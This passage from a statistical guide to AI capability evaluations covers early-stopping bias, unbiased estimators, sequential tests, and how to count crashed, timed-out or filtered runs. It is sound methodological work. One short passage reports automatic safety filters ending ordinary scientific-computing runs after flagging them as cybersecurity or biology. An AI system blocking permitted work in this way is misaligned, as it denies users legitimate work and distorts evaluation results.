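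If heavy tasks are harder than light ones, the formula treats that difference as noise. For example, if the model passes exactly 20% of attempts on every heavy task in Example B and 60% on every light one, the estimated standard error is 5.8 points, all of it due to the gap between the groups. An evaluator who would always include four heavy and sixteen light tasks can instead compute each group's variance around its own average and combine the two variances, but the variance for the heavy tasks is then estimated from only four pass rates.

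Kalton and colleagues recommend design effects for planning surveys and direct variance estimates for analysing them. But direct estimates fail if the model never passes an attempt. Every p̂_i is then zero, and so is P̂, so the estimated variance is zero however many attempts the evaluator made. Resampling does not help, because every resample contains only failures. The evaluator cannot estimate ρ from the data either, because there is no variance to divide between and within tasks. The effective sample size, calculated as P̂(1 − P̂) divided by the estimated variance, is undefined because both quantities are zero.

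A milder version of this problem can occur when the score is above zero. If the model fails every attempt on the four heavy tasks in Example B but passes some of the light ones, measuring each rate from its group's average gives the heavy tasks a variance of zero. The margin of error then comes entirely from tasks that hold 40% of the weight.

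## What does stopping early do to the estimate?

The variance formulas so far assume that a task's results did not influence how many attempts it received. Early stopping often breaks this assumption. The assumption holds if each task would have received the same number of attempts even with different results, as when a power cut ended the session or the evaluator drew lots to decide when to stop. Stopping early then makes the estimate less precise, but each task's observed rate is still correct on average.

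An evaluation has outcome-dependent stopping if the evaluator ended the attempts on a task because of the results seen so far on it. The observed rates are then biased, so their average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation would still be wrong. A design effect can't correct this bias because it only widens the interval around the estimate and doesn't move the estimate itself.

Some stopping rules that seem independent of the results depend on them. For example, if each task has a fixed time budget and failed attempts run longer than successful ones, each failure leaves time for fewer attempts.

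### Stopping at the first success

An evaluator might allow up to ten attempts on each task and stop at the first success. This saves money when the evaluator only wants to know whether the model can do the task at all. Suppose five of the ten tasks in Example A have a success probability of 0.5 and the other five have a probability of 0, so the true average success rate is 25%.

On a task with success probability p, the first success comes on attempt k with probability p(1 − p)^(k−1), and the recorded rate is then 1/k. If all ten attempts fail, the recorded rate is zero. The expected recorded rate is therefore

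Σ p(1 − p)^(k−1)/k, for k from 1 to 10

For p = 0.5, the sum begins 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.042 and comes to 0.693. This is too high because the model passes half of these tasks on the first attempt, and each of those counts as 100%. The five impossible tasks contribute nothing, so the expected task-average rate is 0.693/2, or about 35%. The standard error for these ten tasks is 7 points. With a thousand tasks in the same mix, it would fall to 0.7 points, but the estimate would still be almost ten points too high.

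The pooled rate is wrong in the other direction. Every attempt that the model begins has probability p of passing, so for any stopping rule the expected number of successes on a task is p times the expected number of attempts. As the number of tasks grows, the pooled rate tends to

Σ p_i E(m_i) / Σ E(m_i)

where E(m_i) is the expected number of attempts on task i. That is just under 2 for a task with p = 0.5 and exactly 10 for an impossible one. The limit is (5 × 2 × 0.5)/(5 × 2 + 5 × 10), or 8.3%. The error comes entirely from the extra weight on the impossible tasks.

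An evaluator who had sorted the tasks by difficulty before the first run could pool the attempts within each group of similar tasks, then weight the groups by their number of tasks. In this case, the estimate would be about 25%. This method works only if the tasks in each group are equally difficult.

The upward bias doesn't show in Example A, because each of the five tasks needed exactly two attempts and the task average came out at 25%. If p is 0.5, the chance that all five tasks need exactly two attempts is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand.

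### Unbiased estimates for inverse sampling

Biologists met this problem when counting rare things. Haldane (1945), in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, gave the example of counting 1,000 blood corpuscles. A common type might come out at 20% with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is more precise than many purposes need. A rare type might come out at 1% with a standard error of 0.31 points, which makes it hard to distinguish from 2%. Inverse sampling, which means counting until a fixed number of the type being measured has turned up, gives roughly the same relative precision whether that type is common or rare.

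The usual estimate, successes divided by attempts, is biased under inverse sampling. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that if sampling stops at success number s, and that success arrives on attempt m, an unbiased estimate is

(s − 1)/(m − 1)

with a variance of approximately s(m − s)/(m²(m − 1)). If the fifth success comes on attempt 20, the estimate is 4/19, or 21%, instead of 25%, and its standard error is about 10 points.

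The formula follows from the first attempt. Its result, 1 or 0, is an unbiased estimate of p because the first attempt happens under any stopping rule. All the orders of passes and failures that end with success number s on attempt m are equally likely. The last attempt is always a pass, and the other s − 1 passes can fall anywhere among the first m − 1 attempts, so the share of these orders that begin with a pass is (s − 1)/(m − 1). Replacing the first result with this share reduces noise without adding bias.

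Girshick, Mosteller and Savage extended the method to other stopping rules in 1946. The evaluator counts the orders of passes and failures that reach the observed totals without triggering an earlier stop. The estimate is the share of those orders that begin with a pass. For example, if a task is capped at ten attempts and reaches the cap before its target number of passes, the estimate is the ordinary success rate. *An improved estimator of the mean for a sequential binomial sampling plan* applies the same reasoning to a family of plans that includes inverse sampling.

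If attempts stop at the first success, only one order of passes and failures leads to a first success on attempt k, and it begins with a pass only if k is 1. The unbiased estimate is therefore 1 if the first attempt passed and 0 otherwise, and no other estimate based on the counts is unbiased for every p. Later attempts show whether the model can ever do the task, but they don't change the unbiased estimate of its success rate. If this rule had produced the counts in Example A, the unbiased estimate would be 0%, because no task passed on its first attempt.

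Stopping at the second success instead of the first makes the estimate much more precise. With five tasks at a success rate of 0.5 and five at 0, the standard error of the unbiased task average falls from 11 points to 7, while the expected number of attempts rises only from 60 to 70. The impossible tasks use most of the attempts under either rule.

### Stopping after three opening failures

Many evaluators would rather save money on hopeless tasks. Suppose a task has ten planned attempts, but the evaluator abandons it if the first three fail and records a rate of zero. With all ten attempts, the expected rate would be p. Stopping loses any successes that attempts 4 to 10 would have produced. Those attempts would contribute 0.7p to the expected rate, and the chance of losing them is (1 − p)³. The expected recorded rate is

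p − 0.7p(1 − p)³ = p[1 − 0.7(1 − p)³]

With p = 0.1, the term in brackets is 0.49, so a true rate of 10% appears as 4.9%. The table compares the two rules on a single task.

| True success rate | Expected rate, stopping at first success (cap of ten) | Expected rate, stopping after three opening failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 23.5% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 45.6% |
| 90% | 94.8% | 89.9% |

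Both rules distort low rates the most, and these are often the rates that matter in a test for dangerous capabilities. Stopping after early failures is more worrying because it makes a model look safer than it is. It also distorts comparisons between models. A model with a true rate of 10% would score about a ninth as high as one with a true rate of 50%, when it should score a fifth as high.

Cancer researchers use a similar rule in early drug trials to avoid giving patients a useless treatment. The article *Point estimation following a two-stage group sequential trial* describes a trial of the drug crizotinib that was designed to stop after 12 patients if at most one responded, and otherwise to recruit 23 more. If the true response rate were 10%, the trial would record 7.7% on average. This shortfall is smaller than in the AI example partly because a trial that stopped with one response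 would still record 8%.

Trial statisticians use two kinds of correction. One estimates the bias and subtracts it. The simplest version described in *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* calculates the bias as if the observed rate were the true rate. This does little for the three-failure rule, because the calculated bias is zero when the observed rate is zero. The abandoned tasks that cause the problem therefore receive no correction. With a true rate of 10%, the correction raises the expected estimate only from 4.9% to 6.6%.

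The other correction, which *Identifying combined design and analysis procedures in two-stage trials* also covers, counts orders as before. A task with s passes in ten attempts has C(10, s) possible orders, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. C(7, s) of these begin with three failures and would have stopped early. C(9, s − 1) begin with a pass. The unbiased estimate is

C(9, s − 1) / [C(10, s) − C(7, s)]

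For one pass in ten attempts, the corrected estimate is 1/3. That is too high for the task itself, but it offsets the zeros recorded for similar tasks whose only pass would have come on attempts 4 to 10. The correction is therefore useful for an average over many tasks, but a report should not present the figures for individual tasks as measured rates. The correction also requires a stopping rule that the evaluator wrote down and followed. If the evaluator instead decided case by case when to stop, nobody can count the orders of passes and failures that would have triggered a stop.

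### Zero-success bounds after early stopping

Although three opening failures give a biased rate, they still support a valid upper limit. The zero-success bound at 95% confidence is the highest success rate at which k failures in a row would still have a 5% chance, or

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

After three failures the bound is 63%, and after ten it is 26%.

The bound stays valid even if the evaluator checks the results after every attempt and stops at will. After k failures, the bound is too low only if (1 − p)^k is below 0.05, where p is the true success rate. Let k* be the smallest number of failures for which this holds. A wrong bound can appear only if the model fails its first k* attempts. The probability of that is (1 − p)^k*, which is below 5% by definition, and the evaluator's choice of when to stop cannot raise it.

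The calculation must use only the attempts actually made. Counting the seven cancelled attempts as failures would lower the upper bound from 63% to 26%. A model with a true success rate of 40% fails three times in a row 22% of the time, so the 26% bound would be wrong far more often than the stated 5%.

Once a task has a success, this argument no longer applies, and the interval must account for the stopping rule. Kirk and Fay's *Exact Binary Sequential Designs and Analysis* provides software that computes exact intervals for pass/fail sequences with planned stopping points.

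### Early stopping in Inspect

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) evaluation tool, has an interface for early stopping. Inspect calls a task a "sample" and a repeated attempt an "epoch". According to AISI's *Early Stopping* documentation, the evaluator supplies a program with four functions. The first registers the evaluation at the start. The second runs before each attempt and can cancel it. The third receives the score of each completed attempt, and the fourth returns any notes for the log when the evaluation ends. The log lists every cancelled attempt and can include a reason for each.

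The interface lets the evaluator choose the stopping rule, and whether stopping early biases the estimate depends on that rule. The documentation's example cancels attempts at random, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. But the first use case on AISI's list is to skip a task's remaining attempts once the results are consistently right or consistently wrong.

Suppose the evaluator stops when the first three of ten attempts all agree. Three opening passes record 100% and three opening failures record 0%. The same reasoning as for the three-failure rule gives a bias of

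0.7p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Stopping early in this way pushes every task's estimated success rate away from 50%. On average, a task with a true rate of 10% is estimated at 5%, and one with a true rate of 90% at 95%. The bias is largest for tasks with true rates near 21% and 79%, at 6.7 percentage points. In a suite with as many easy tasks as hard ones, these errors roughly cancel in the task average. In a suite of hard tasks, the estimates are all biased downwards. Even in a mixed suite, threat weights can keep the errors from cancelling.

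Readers can see from the log how many attempts each task lost, but they also need the exact stopping rule to correct the estimate. Publishing the stopping program with the counts would give them that rule.

### AISI's optstop

AISI also publishes optstop, a ready-made stopping tool that works with Inspect. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes the tool as stopping when the estimate is precise enough, rather than after a particular run of passes or failures. On that basis, it can end the attempts on one task or end a whole grouping, usually all the tasks in one benchmark for one model.

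The main rule stops sampling when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. If the statistical model is right, this interval contains the true rate with 97% probability. For estimates that converge too slowly, the tool uses a fallback rule. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops when the line is nearly flat and shows no sign of becoming steeper. A grouping that meets neither rule runs to its full planned budget.

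The optstop tool fits a hierarchical model to a group of pass/fail tasks. Each task has its own success probability p, and the model assumes that the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], follow a bell curve across tasks. It estimates the curve's centre and spread from the data. For a task with few attempts, the model also uses data from the other tasks, which moves the task's estimate towards the group's average. The tool then averages the estimated probabilities with equal weight per task, so it estimates the task-average rate.

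Borrowing information across tasks can remove much of the bias from early stopping. In the example with five tasks at 0.5 and five at 0, suppose the model allows only these two success rates. It would estimate 50% for a task passed on the first attempt, where the raw rate is 100%, and almost 0% for a task with ten failures. The expected average would be the correct 25%.

Pilditch also appeals to the stopping rule principle. The probability of a particular sequence with s passes in m attempts is p^s(1 − p)^(m−s), whatever made the evaluator stop, so a Bayesian analysis gives the same answer under any stopping rule. Its conclusions are right if the prior and the hierarchical model are right, so they depend heavily on both, and the estimate can still be biased for a given model under test. A bell curve poorly describes a suite in which the model always passes some tasks and never passes others.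 Pilditch notes that the principle holds for the grouping-level model but not strictly for single tasks, where optstop adjusts its prior to the data.

The tool has a safeguard for rare successes. When estimated performance is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval width by five before comparing it with the target, so a five-point target becomes a one-point target. It also makes the fallback rule five times stricter. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a shorter introduction to the tool, explains that a test may be run specifically to find a single rare success. The introduction recommends trying the tool on finished evaluations first, then in a shadow mode that runs every planned attempt and reports what stopping would have saved, before letting it stop live runs. Tasks should come in random order, so that an early stop does not leave mostly easy or mostly hard ones.

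### The evidence for optstop

Pilditch tested the tool in shadow mode on nine evaluations, covering three kinds of score (pass/fail, rubric grades and continuous scores) at low, middle and high performance. Each had about 200 tasks with ten attempts per task. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from the shortened runs differed from those from the full runs by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

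The result is weaker for low pass/fail scores. The lowest of the three pass/fail evaluations scored near 5%, and optstop would have stopped it after 318 of 2,000 attempts. The full score was about 0.6 points higher than the shortened one, with an interval from 1.0 point lower to 2.5 points higher, so the data are compatible with an error as large as half the score. Pilditch classed this evaluation and two others as undecided, then pooled all nine and found an average difference of 0.0003. But the pass/fail evaluations have much wider margins of error than the rest and account for about a twentieth of the weight in that pooled figure.

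The experiment also provides little evidence about stopping single tasks. Its target width was 0.05, and even ten failures in a row leave an interval about 0.25 wide for one task. If the same target applied to single tasks and to groupings, no pass/fail task could have met it within ten attempts. The savings would then have come from ending whole groupings after hundreds of attempts, when the bias from outcome-dependent stopping is small. The larger biases in the table above arise when a few results determine whether a single task is stopped.

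A separate simulation checked the intervals with ten attempts on every task and no early stopping. Nominal 94% intervals contained the true population rate only about 80% of the time for rates between 10% and 90%. Pilditch attributes this partly to finite samples. A simpler explanation that fits the figures is that the interval describes the average over the tasks in the suite, while the simulation compared it with the average of the population that the tasks came from. The simulated tasks had a ρ of 1/11, so with ten attempts each, the between-task and within-task terms are equal. An interval that includes only the within-task term should cover the population rate 82% of the time and have an average width of 0.071, almost exactly the reported 0.070. At a ρ of 0.5, the same kind of interval would cover the population rate less than half the time. Evaluators should therefore read optstop's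 precision target as applying to the tasks in the suite.

None of the nine evaluations triggered the safeguard, because every score was above 1%. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic pass/fail data with 200 tasks and ten attempts each. In the hardest condition, the true rate was 0.65%. Without the safeguard, sampling stopped after 120 attempts with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With the multiplier of five, sampling stopped after 910 attempts with an estimate of 0.8%. Multipliers of 10 and 50 used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 attempts and improved accuracy only slightly.

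This test used a trigger of 10%, but the default is 1%. The estimate at attempt 120 was 2.7%, which is below the trigger in the test but above the default. If optstop compares that estimate with the trigger, the default settings would have left the safeguard off and the run would have stopped at 120 attempts. The prior pulls early estimates towards 50%, so the estimate for a model that very rarely succeeds can be too high to turn on the safeguard. An evaluator who expects success rates of a few percent or less should set a higher trigger and check it on simulated data first.

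### Sequential tests and confidence sequences

A stopping rule based on interval width or statistical significance requires the evaluator to check the results repeatedly, and each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. An ordinary 95% interval misses 5% of the time if the evaluator computes it once, at a planned point. If the evaluator computes it at ten evenly spaced points, at least one of the ten intervals will miss about 19% of the time.

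*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the group sequential test, a method from clinical trials. The evaluator decides in advance how many times to look at the results and applies a stricter significance threshold at every look. With ten looks, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to about 2.56, which makes each interval about 30% wider. The evaluator may then stop at any look for any reason, such as a narrow enough interval, a clear difference between two models or a score safely below a capability threshold.

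On a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text, stopping at a margin of 2.5 points reduced the number of examples used by 80%. The method also uses more examples for close comparisons. It separated 76% of 1,000 pairs of strong models, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. But Arviv and colleagues assume independent observations. With repeated attempts at the same tasks, an evaluator would have to treat each task as one observation or include the design effect. Either would reduce the savings.

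With a confidence sequence, evaluators don't need to decide in advance when to check the results. The sequence gives an interval after each attempt, constructed so that the chance of even one interval missing the true value is at most 5%. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct such sequences for a fixed set of questions and use earlier models' results to choose which question to ask next. Choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than their adaptive rules. One reason is that if a rule rarely picks certain questions, it has to give each answer to them a large weight, and the interval must allow for that.

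Both methods control how often the interval is wrong, but neither makes the final score unbiased. If a run stops because its score has just crossed a threshold, that score will still tend to be too extreme.

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) sets out two ways to handle unequal task weights. If the evaluator needs only one weighted score, each new attempt can go to a task drawn at random with probability W_i. The plain average of the results then estimates the threat-weighted rate, and one confidence sequence covers it. The evaluator can instead keep a separate valid interval for every task and combine them, but this takes many more attempts to reach the same precision. In Hait's simplified comparison with equally weighted groups, the combined interval is wider by a factor of at least the square root of the number of groups. For twenty tasks that factor is about 4.5, and offsetting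 it takes about twenty times as many attempts. The separate intervals are worth the extra attempts only if someone needs the individual results or may want to change the weights later.

Hait's framework also allows past results to influence which task comes next. If task i has probability π_i of receiving the next attempt, the evaluator multiplies the result by W_i/π_i, and the average still estimates the weighted rate. For a task with a weight of 0.05 and a selection probability of 0.01, each result is multiplied by 5. This works only if the evaluator sets the probabilities before seeing the attempt's result and keeps them above zero for every task with a positive weight. Abandoning a task after three failures, or after its first success, sets its probability to zero, and reweighting can't correct the resulting bias. Keeping a small chance of returning to such tasks saves almost as many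 attempts and allows the bias to be corrected.

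## How should crashed and timed-out runs be counted?

A crash or timeout can end an attempt for reasons the evaluator didn't choose and may not know, whereas an evaluator who stops a task early knows the rule that ended it. The evaluator then has to decide how to count the crashed or timed-out attempt.

Suppose a task has ten planned attempts. The model passes one and fails three, and the other six end without a score. The evaluator has four options.

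| Treatment | Scored attempts (m_i) | Success rate | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the lost attempts | 4 | 25% | they would have passed as often as the others |
| Count them as failures | 10 | 10% | every one of them would have failed |
| Rerun them | 10 | 10% to 70%, depending on the new results | the reruns pass as often as the lost attempts would have |
| Report worst-case limits | 4 | between 10% and 70% | always |

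Worst-case limits give the pass rate if every lost attempt would have failed and the pass rate if every one would have passed. Whatever caused the losses, the rate from ten completed attempts would lie within these limits. The other treatments give a single figure, but each relies on an assumption about how the lost attempts would have ended.

### Losses related to success

Let p be the model's true success rate on a task. Suppose faults remove a share a of the attempts that would have passed and a share b of those that would have failed. Counting lost attempts as failures gives an expected rate of p(1 − a). Dropping them gives

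p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

Rerunning each lost attempt until it produces a score gives the same expected rate as dropping it, because the reruns are subject to the same faults. Reruns restore the attempt count m_i, but if successful and failed attempts are lost at different rates, the estimate stays biased. The table shows the effect for a true rate of 20%.

| Would-be passes lost | Would-be failures lost | Rate if dropped or rerun | Rate if counted as failures | Worst-case limits |
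|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 14% | 14% to 44% |
| 50% | 10% | 12% | 10% | 10% to 28% |
| 10% | 50% | 31% | 18% | 18% to 60% |

Dropping and rerunning both work in the first row, where faults are equally likely to affect successes and failures. Often they aren't equally likely, because longer attempts have more time to hit a fault. Suppose 5% of running attempts crash each hour for reasons unrelated to the model. If a successful attempt takes eight hours and a failing one gives up after one hour, faults remove 34% of the successes and 5% of the failures. A true success rate of 20% would then be measured as 15%. Productive attempts are also more likely to reach memory limits, because they get as far as building and running large programs, and more likely to reach a provider's limits on how much text a model may process.

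However, longer attempts aren't always better. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models 146 problems in biological data analysis, with three runs per problem. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 26% of the runs it finished in one step and 50% of those that took six or more. Two Grok models reached the 100-step limit in 119 runs, about 14% of their total, and failed all of them, often after repeatedly producing output in the wrong format. Dropping those runs would have raised their combined pass rate from 23.7% to 27.5%, rewarding the models for getting stuck. The same rule for lost runs can therefore bias two models' results in opposite directions.

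### Dropped runs and runs scored as zero

Dropping an attempt shifts its weight to the other attempts on the same task, or to all other attempts if the rate is pooled. It also reduces the effective sample size, most of all when the task is heavily weighted.

If a task has no usable attempts, it has no success rate. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. A model that scored 70% on 477 problems could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

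With unequal weights, the evaluator also has to decide how to reassign a missing task's weight. In the version of Example B where the model passes 20% of attempts on heavy tasks and 60% on light ones, the threat-weighted rate is 36%. If one heavy task drops out and the evaluator rescales all the other weights, the rate rises to 38.8%. If the evaluator instead divides the missing weight among the three remaining heavy tasks, the rate stays at 36%. The second rule is better here because the missing task probably resembles the other heavy tasks.

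Excluding runs that end in errors can remove a lot of data. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. To find out why agents fail, they kept only the runs that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. This removed about 27% of the runs, which had ended in infrastructure errors such as crashed test environments, provider interruptions and failed logins. The filter did not affect the leaderboard scores. If a score did leave out 27% of runs, spread evenly across tasks, and the remaining runs had a pass rate of 50%, the pass rate for all runs could be as low as 36.5% if every missing run would have failed, or as high as 63.5% if every one would have passed.

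Other benchmarks score lost runs as zero. *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests whether prepared instructions help AI agents, does this for runs that end without a scored result. Only 78 of its 9,396 runs ended this way, 72 of them because a command exceeded its time limit, so the treatment hardly matters. Agents fully solved 31.3% of tasks without the instructions and 47.7% with them, a gain of 16.4 points. Under worst-case assumptions about the lost runs, the gain would be between 15.8 and 17.4 points. *InfraBench* (Gao and colleagues) also scores a missing attempt as zero. One missing attempt among its 36 can lower the overall score by up to 2.8 points.

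Scoring runs lost to crashes or timeouts as zero is cautious when a high score is an achievement, because developers can't gain from runs that crash. For a dangerous capability, it is incautious because it gives the lowest success rate compatible with the data, making the model look as safe as possible. It also includes attempts that measured nothing in the attempt count m_i, which makes the margin of error too narrow.

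### Reruns

In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent handles reports that arrive from its helper agents while it is working. They repeated every run affected by an infrastructure failure, but a run that reached 2,400 seconds or used up its budget of model responses ended and was scored.

Infrastructure failures can be hard to spot. In checks by Zeng and colleagues, people reviewed 405 randomly chosen runs and agreed with the automatic grader on 96.6% of the items scored. All the disagreements came from infrastructure failures that had been mistaken for ordinary results. The team fixed the faults and reran every affected run.

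The reviewers' random choice of runs matters because evaluators are more likely to look for technical trouble in a surprising failure than in a pass, and any rerun that follows gives the model a second chance. Suppose a model passes half its attempts, and an evaluator wrongly blames the infrastructure for a fifth of the failures and reruns them. The recorded pass rate will average 55%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Accelerate Bench*, whose 32 tasks give an agent eight hours to make a scientific program run faster. If an infrastructure or provider failure stops a run, they replace it with a new run fixed in advance and use the new result, whatever it is.

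They also published an account of the runs behind an earlier version of the benchmark. Eight agents had three scored runs on each task, 768 in all. Another 349 runs ended in faults or had no usable result:

| Reason | Runs |
|---|---|
| The provider's service failed even after retries | 215 |
| The infrastructure cancelled the run | 108 |
| The infrastructure caused an error during the run | 18 |
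| The run ended in an error of unknown cause | 4 |
| The grading program failed or gave no result | 4 |

About 45 runs were lost for every 100 scored. A results table with no gaps would not show these losses. Another 65 valid runs were left out because only the three most recent counted, and 13 were replaced by continuations. The choice of runs never depended on their scores.

A continuation resumes an interrupted session. Unlike a fresh rerun, it keeps the progress of a long and productive attempt, which doesn't have to get through the whole eight hours again without interruption. In Accelerate Bench, however, each continuation received a new eight-hour limit. An earlier set of 842 runs included 91 continuations, and ten of these took more than eight hours when combined with the runs they continued. Limiting each continuation to the time remaining would have kept the earlier progress without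 giving some attempts extra time.

### Infrastructure faults and the agent's own failures

All of these rules depend on deciding who or what caused a loss. This is easy when a machine never starts, which gives no information about the model, or when the agent writes a program that loops forever, which is the agent's own failure. Liu and colleagues treat lost cloud jobs and provider outages as infrastructure faults, but they score runs that time out, run out of memory or exceed the model's limit on text.

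Blaming the agent for exceeding a limit is reasonable if the limit is part of the task and a good solution fits within it. Buchanan and colleagues found that on some Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, even the reference solution, which the task's author supplied as a correct answer, reached the limit on memory or disk space. The repaired version of the benchmark gives the reference solution at least one and a half times the resources it needs. They also describe earlier repairs by the company Z.ai, which included installing a program whose absence had crashed the agent. According to Z.ai, changes to the task environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

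In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026), Anthropic measured the effect of memory and processor limits by running the same model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs when the system strictly enforced each task's stated resources, 2.1% with three times those resources, and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

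Raising the limits from the strict setting to three times the stated resources changed the success rate by no more than chance would explain. It therefore seems that most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, although the noise could hide a small gain. Still, a brief spike in memory use can kill a run that would have succeeded, as ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) explains.

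Beyond three times the stated resources, the extra memory and processing power also changed what the agents could do. Over the whole range, success rose by 6 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 5.3, so even if every run saved from an error had passed, some of the gain must have come from runs that would otherwise have finished and failed. An agent with plenty of memory can install large software packages or use methods that a smaller machine can't run. Worst-case limits don't cover this effect, because they concern only the lost attempts under the original conditions. An evaluator who reruns only the lost attempts with more memory is mixing two versions of the task.

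The limits in Terminal-Bench 4.0 were set using Anthropic's approach, which is to run the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then choose limits low enough to be practical but high enough not to affect the scores. This version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors occur when the model refuses a task or exceeds its output limit, so they come from the model rather than the machines.

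Timeouts are harder to classify because they reflect speed as well as ability. In the Terminal-Bench audit, more than half of the failed runs had timed out. But when the graders checked what agents had left behind, 11.8% of the timed-out runs passed, so an evaluator should grade a timed-out run before recording it as a failure.

Many of the other timed-out agents only needed more time. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4's scores in two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools) differed by about 20 points. Allowing up to 32 times as long removed most of that gap. A timeout is a failure if the claim is about what a model can do in an hour, but for claims about what an attacker could eventually achieve, the evaluator needs a longer limit or should report the rate under both limits.

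A provider's safety system can also stop a run. In Accelerate Bench, automatic filters ended three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs after flagging them as related to cybersecurity or biology, although the tasks were ordinary scientific computing. Liu and colleagues counted the three as failures, which gave Opus a score of 59.4%, compared with 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. Each task's score is the share of running time the agent saved, so the worst-case limits on the full score are 59.4% and 68.8%. The leading score, 67.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, falls within these limits. To match it, Opus would have had to save an average of 85% of the running time on the three missing tasks.

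A filtered run counts as a failure if the evaluator wants to know what ordinary customers can do with the model and its filters in place. If the claim is about the model's underlying abilities, the filter has removed the evidence, and it is most likely to do so on the tasks that carry the most weight in a threat assessment. Rerunning with the filter on would probably lose the same attempts again, so the evaluator would need access to the model without the filter.

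### Worst-case limits in Example B

Suppose the model in Example B records no successes, and each of the four heavy tasks has lost six of its ten attempts. That leaves 176 scored attempts and 24 lost ones. If the evaluator counts the lost attempts as failures, the report will show a rate of 0% on what appear to be 200 scored attempts. Dropping them also gives 0%. This agreement isn't reassuring, because neither method allows for any success among the lost attempts.

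Let a_i be the number of planned attempts on task i, s_i the number of recorded successes and l_i the number of lost attempts. The worst-case limits for the weighted rate are

lower limit = Σ W_i s_i/a_i

upper limit = Σ W_i (s_i + l_i)/a_i

The gap between the upper and lower limits is Σ W_i l_i/a_i, the weighted share of attempts lost. In this example, the lower limit is zero. If every lost attempt would have succeeded, each heavy task would have a success rate of 60%. These tasks hold 60% of the weight, so the upper limit is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

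The evaluation lost only 12% of its attempts, but the limits are three times as wide as that because all the lost attempts were on heavy tasks. If the 24 lost attempts had been spread evenly over eight light tasks, the upper limit would be 6%. Evaluators should therefore report how many attempts each task lost. The limits also describe only what the 200 planned attempts would have shown, so they leave out the further uncertainty about the model's true success rate.

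A rate of 36% would require the model to have passed every attempt that was lost and failed every heavy attempt that was scored. Random faults would almost never produce this pattern. If a task had six passes in ten attempts and six attempts were lost at random, the chance of losing exactly the six passes would be 1 in 210. The chance of this happening on four such tasks would be about one in two billion.

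The full range is reasonable if success could cause an attempt to be lost. For example, every working attack might need more memory than the test machine has, or a safety filter might cut off any attempt that gets close to succeeding. In either case, the evaluation could not have recorded a success on the heavy tasks, however capable the model was. The full range is also a sensible starting point when nobody knows why the attempts ended.

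Between the two extremes, the evaluator can calculate how often the lost attempts would have to succeed to change a decision. If they would have passed at rate q, the threat-weighted rate would be 0.36q, which would reach a 10% threshold only if q were at least 28%. Someone who knows the tasks and has read the logs may be able to judge whether a rate that high is plausible.

The evaluator can also use the logs to narrow the limits directly. Suppose the evaluator finds that five of the six lost attempts on each heavy task ended while the machine was starting, before the model had done anything. Those losses can't have depended on how the attempt was going, so the evaluator can safely drop them. Each heavy task then has four failures and one unknown result, and the upper limit falls to 0.6 × 1/5, or 12%.

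Rerunning those five attempts on each task is better still. If the reruns all fail, each heavy task has nine failures and one unknown result, and the upper limit is 6%. Each completed rerun of a heavy task narrows the gap between the limits by 1.5 points, by lowering the upper limit if it fails or raising the lower one if it passes. A rerun of a light task narrows the gap by only 0.25 points, so heavy tasks should be rerun first.

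If the last lost attempt on each heavy task ended because the agent ran out of memory after hours of work, a rerun under the same memory limit would not justify narrowing the bounds. The rerun might crash in the same way, or it might finish only because the agent tried something less ambitious. The evaluator can keep the upper bound at 6%, or raise the memory limit and repeat all ten attempts on each of those tasks.

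## What can be concluded when every attempt fails?

Suppose the model in Example B fails all 200 attempts and every run produces a score. Its measured success rate is 0% under any task weights, and the usual formulas give a standard error of zero. The model may still be able to do the tasks, because a model with a low success rate can easily fail 200 times in a row. The evaluator can still report an upper bound on its success rate, but that bound depends heavily on the task weights.

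### The rule of three

The zero-success bound for repeated failures on one task also holds for n independent attempts across a suite, if they all have the same success probability. At 95% confidence it is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Kaur traces this approximation, called the rule of three, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The bound is 1.5% for 200 attempts and 0.57% for the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

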